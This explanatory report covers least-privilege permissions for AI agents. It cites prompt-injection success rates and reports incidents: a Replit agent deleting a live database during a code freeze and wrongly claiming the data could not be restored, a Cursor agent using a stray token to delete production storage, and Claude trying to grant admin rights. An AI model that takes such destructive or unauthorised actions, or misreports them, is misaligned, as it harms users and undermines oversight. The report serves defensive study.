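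Agents also give attackers a new way to misuse permissions without breaking into the machine. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. How often this works varies greatly between models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but in only 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards. Saying only that an agent "may" misuse a permission therefore leaves out a roughly 200-fold difference in how often these attacks succeed.

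An agent cannot necessarily use every permission it holds, because its tools also limit what it can do. If its only tool reads one database table, it cannot use the rest of its role's permissions unless the tool has a flaw. Limiting tools is a good defense for agents with a fixed job, but a much weaker one for coding agents, which often have a shell and can use it to send any request their credentials allow.

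An approval step can stop a harmful action only if the reviewer notices the danger. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, whereas an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support making the classifier its default. Even so, the testers rejected so few of the commands that a company shouldn't rely on people to review every action.

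The hardest objection to stricter permission limits for agents is that nobody has shown that agents make harmful mistakes more often than scripts or people do. A script with a wrong folder name can delete the wrong files every night, while an agent might notice the error. The usual reply is that a developer can read a script's calls in advance but can't list everything an agent might do. That makes an agent's mistakes harder to predict, but not necessarily more frequent. This unpredictability is a reason for a company to be stricter about an agent's excess permissions than a script's, but to learn how much stricter, it would have to count harmful actions by both on comparable tasks.

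### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, during which nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

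When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced text saying that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The problem with its access is clearer, because no task needed the right to delete live data during a freeze, and the freeze was only an instruction that removed no permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

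The permission gap might not have revealed this danger. If the agent had been changing the same database while it built the application, a log would have shown those permissions in regular use.

In April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted production data that the company PocketOS hosted on Railway. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API carried out the command immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

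heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes the company's founder, Crane, who said he had created the token only to add and remove custom domains and had not known that it could delete volumes. The whole incident took nine seconds. If the token's only use had been to manage domains, comparing its permissions with its activity would have exposed the excess. But a review of the agent's own permissions would have missed it, because the agent was using a credential that nobody had meant to give it.

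Abdelwahab writes that the token had the broadest access Railway offers and that a suitable narrower one existed. Some of the narrower tokens he describes cover a single workspace, project or environment. He mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which is designed for outside applications acting on a user's behalf. An ordinary token limited to the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

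The cause of a third case is disputed. In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was interrupted in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarizes a Financial Times report that Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, had decided to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The Decoder quotes the company's statement that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

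Oso cites the outage as an example of the danger agents pose, without mentioning Amazon's denial. Even by Amazon's account, excess permissions contributed to the outage. But if an engineer could have done the same damage by hand, the case doesn't show that an agent made those permissions more dangerous.

### How to limit an agent's access

The company in the example could limit its agent in four steps, starting with giving the agent an identity that it shares with no other agent or program. The company could then see what this agent did and shut it down without stopping anything else. Microsoft recommends recording a named owner and a purpose for each identity. The company should also remove other credentials from the machine, since a separate identity would not have helped PocketOS while the token was still there.

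Next, the company sets a fixed upper limit that no task can exceed, for example with an AWS permissions boundary. The agent in the example might be able to read and correct sales records but never change anyone's access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest limiting combinations of permissions too. Under one of their rules, an agent may not combine reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data and sending information outside the company in the same session, because the text could contain instructions to send out the data. The rule would still apply after the agent lost permission to read the data, since the data might still be in the model's context.

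Within that limit, the company issues a credential for each task. If an employee asks the agent to correct an order, a separate program issues a credential that lets the agent read and edit that order for, say, 20 minutes. The agent must not issue the credential itself, because a prompt injection could lead it to ask for too much access. When the credential expires, the agent returns to a small set of everyday permissions. GitHub already offers application tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

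*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task rather than to a persistent identity. Microsoft advises making the permissions temporary but keeping the same identity across tasks, which preserves a continuous record of the agent's activity. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

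Finally, a person approves actions that the company can't reverse. Microsoft suggests requiring approval for deleting data, exporting it and changing privileges. Approvals work better when they are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

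Providers can also make fewer actions irreversible. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its API. A delay can't help with exports, because a company can't recall data that has already left its systems.

Privilege changes need particular care because an agent can give others more access than they need. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automatic classifier blocked the attempt.

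### Tests of task-scoped permissions

Recent tests suggest that task-scoped permissions can prevent a great deal of harm, but that choosing the right permissions for each task is difficult.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) examined separately which action a model chose and whether the service carried it out. Hagverdiyev gave five small models 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and added a malicious instruction to the material they read. For example, a model asked to summarize a report might find an instruction to delete it. He recorded the action each model requested, then submitted the identical request with a broad credential and with three kinds of task-scoped credential, so that no credential could look safer only because the model had behaved better that time.

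The service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions with the broad credential, depending on the model. It carried out none with any of the task-scoped credentials, and it never refused a permitted request. The models were just as easy to mislead with the task-scoped credentials, but the harmful requests they made failed.

The perfect score depends on permissions that Hagverdiyev wrote himself for each task. It shows that a service can enforce correct limits, but not that a company can work out what those limits should be. He also didn't check whether the models finished their tasks correctly. After a refusal, between 54% and 100% of attempts continued safely, depending on the model, but an attempt could count as continuing safely even if the model took no further action.

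A smaller experiment by Hagverdiyev did measure task completion, using six tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with task-scoped ones. In those runs, the models completed the user's task five times with broad permissions and six times with task-scoped ones. Without an attack, they completed it in nine of 24 runs under each condition. Task-scoped permissions did not noticeably reduce completion, but the models failed so often that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

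*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the harder part, predicting permissions from a task description. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

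However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. At that rate, if a company's agents handled 1,000 tasks a day, about 230 would fail or stop to ask for more access. If a person had to answer each request, they could start approving requests automatically, the same habit that makes permission prompts unreliable.

The 84.4% figure also counts the removal of needed permissions as a success. The remaining exposure averaged 4.85 points per task, of which only about 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need. The system had therefore removed nearly all the excess, and most further reductions would have stopped tasks from working.

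A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission from 11% of tasks but gave 42% at least one they didn't need. For the small model at comparable settings, the figures were 21% and 23%. Noyan decided before the experiments that a usable system should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. He thinks finer permissions would help, since a single right to read databases covers both harmless and highly sensitive data.

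In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined in advance which permissions were sufficient for each task and trained a small model to stay within them. On 500 new tasks, the rate of errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of attempts completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These results come from one selected training run, so a typical run may do less well.

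Training has to target the unnecessary use of powerful tools specifically. Yang and colleagues found that general safety training made one model much less likely to carry out harmful requests, but its rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice reduced the rate for another model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27.0%. Despite this large improvement, the model still chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than a quarter of cases, which is too often for a company to rely on it. Tu and Tu likewise see training as a supplement to enforced permissions, not a replacement for them.

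### Measuring permissions held against permissions needed

An agent's log includes both needed and accidental uses of permissions, so a company should compare the permissions the agent held during each task with those the task needed. The excess is the share of held permissions that the task didn't need (1 minus precision), and the shortfall is the share of needed permissions that the agent lacked (1 minus recall).

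Suppose a typical task for the agent in the example needs five permissions, and the company tries a credential that grants six, including four of those five.

| Access during the task | Permissions held | Needed permissions held | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original role | 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Role right-sized to the agent's log | 140 | 5 of 5 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Credential for the task | 6 | 4 of 5 | 33.3% | 20% |

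The right-sized role has a permission gap of zero over 90 days, but 96.4% of its permissions are unnecessary during a typical task. The task credential has far fewer excess permissions, but it lacks one that the task needs to finish. A company that reported only excess permissions could improve its score by withholding all permissions, including those its tasks need.

Neither fraction accounts for how dangerous each permission is or how long the agent holds it. Parkinson and colleagues propose a measure called authority-time, which multiplies the power of each permission above the agent's everyday level by the time the agent holds it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Permission to write to one database for 20 minutes would score 60, while the same permission held all day would score 4,320. The measure doesn't show whether the task needed the permission,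 so a company should also calculate the score for unneeded permissions alone.

Determining which permissions a task needs is difficult. People can decide in advance, as they did in the tests by Noyan and by Tu and Tu. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the originals in Noyan's dataset, but that dataset has only 15 permissions, and real companies have many more, along with less tidy policies.

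A company can also test whether a task needs a particular permission by removing that permission and repeating the task in a copy of its systems. If the agent still completes the task, the task didn't need that permission. The tester should leave it out while testing the next one, because either of two permissions may be enough. If the tester restored the first before removing the second, both would look unnecessary, but removing both would make the task fail. Starting with the most dangerous permissions makes sense because the agent then keeps the safer of two alternatives. Each test needs several runs, since an agent may do the task differently each time.

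These measurements don't cover everything that matters in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these architectures, and proposes measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delays as well as prevented attacks. The delay from automated checks may be the smallest of these problems. In Hagverdiyev's test, requests checked by a separate policy program took a median of 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about two for requests using the broad credential. But a person who has to approve a missing permission may take minutes or hours, so a company should record how many of its agents' tasks had to wait for approval.
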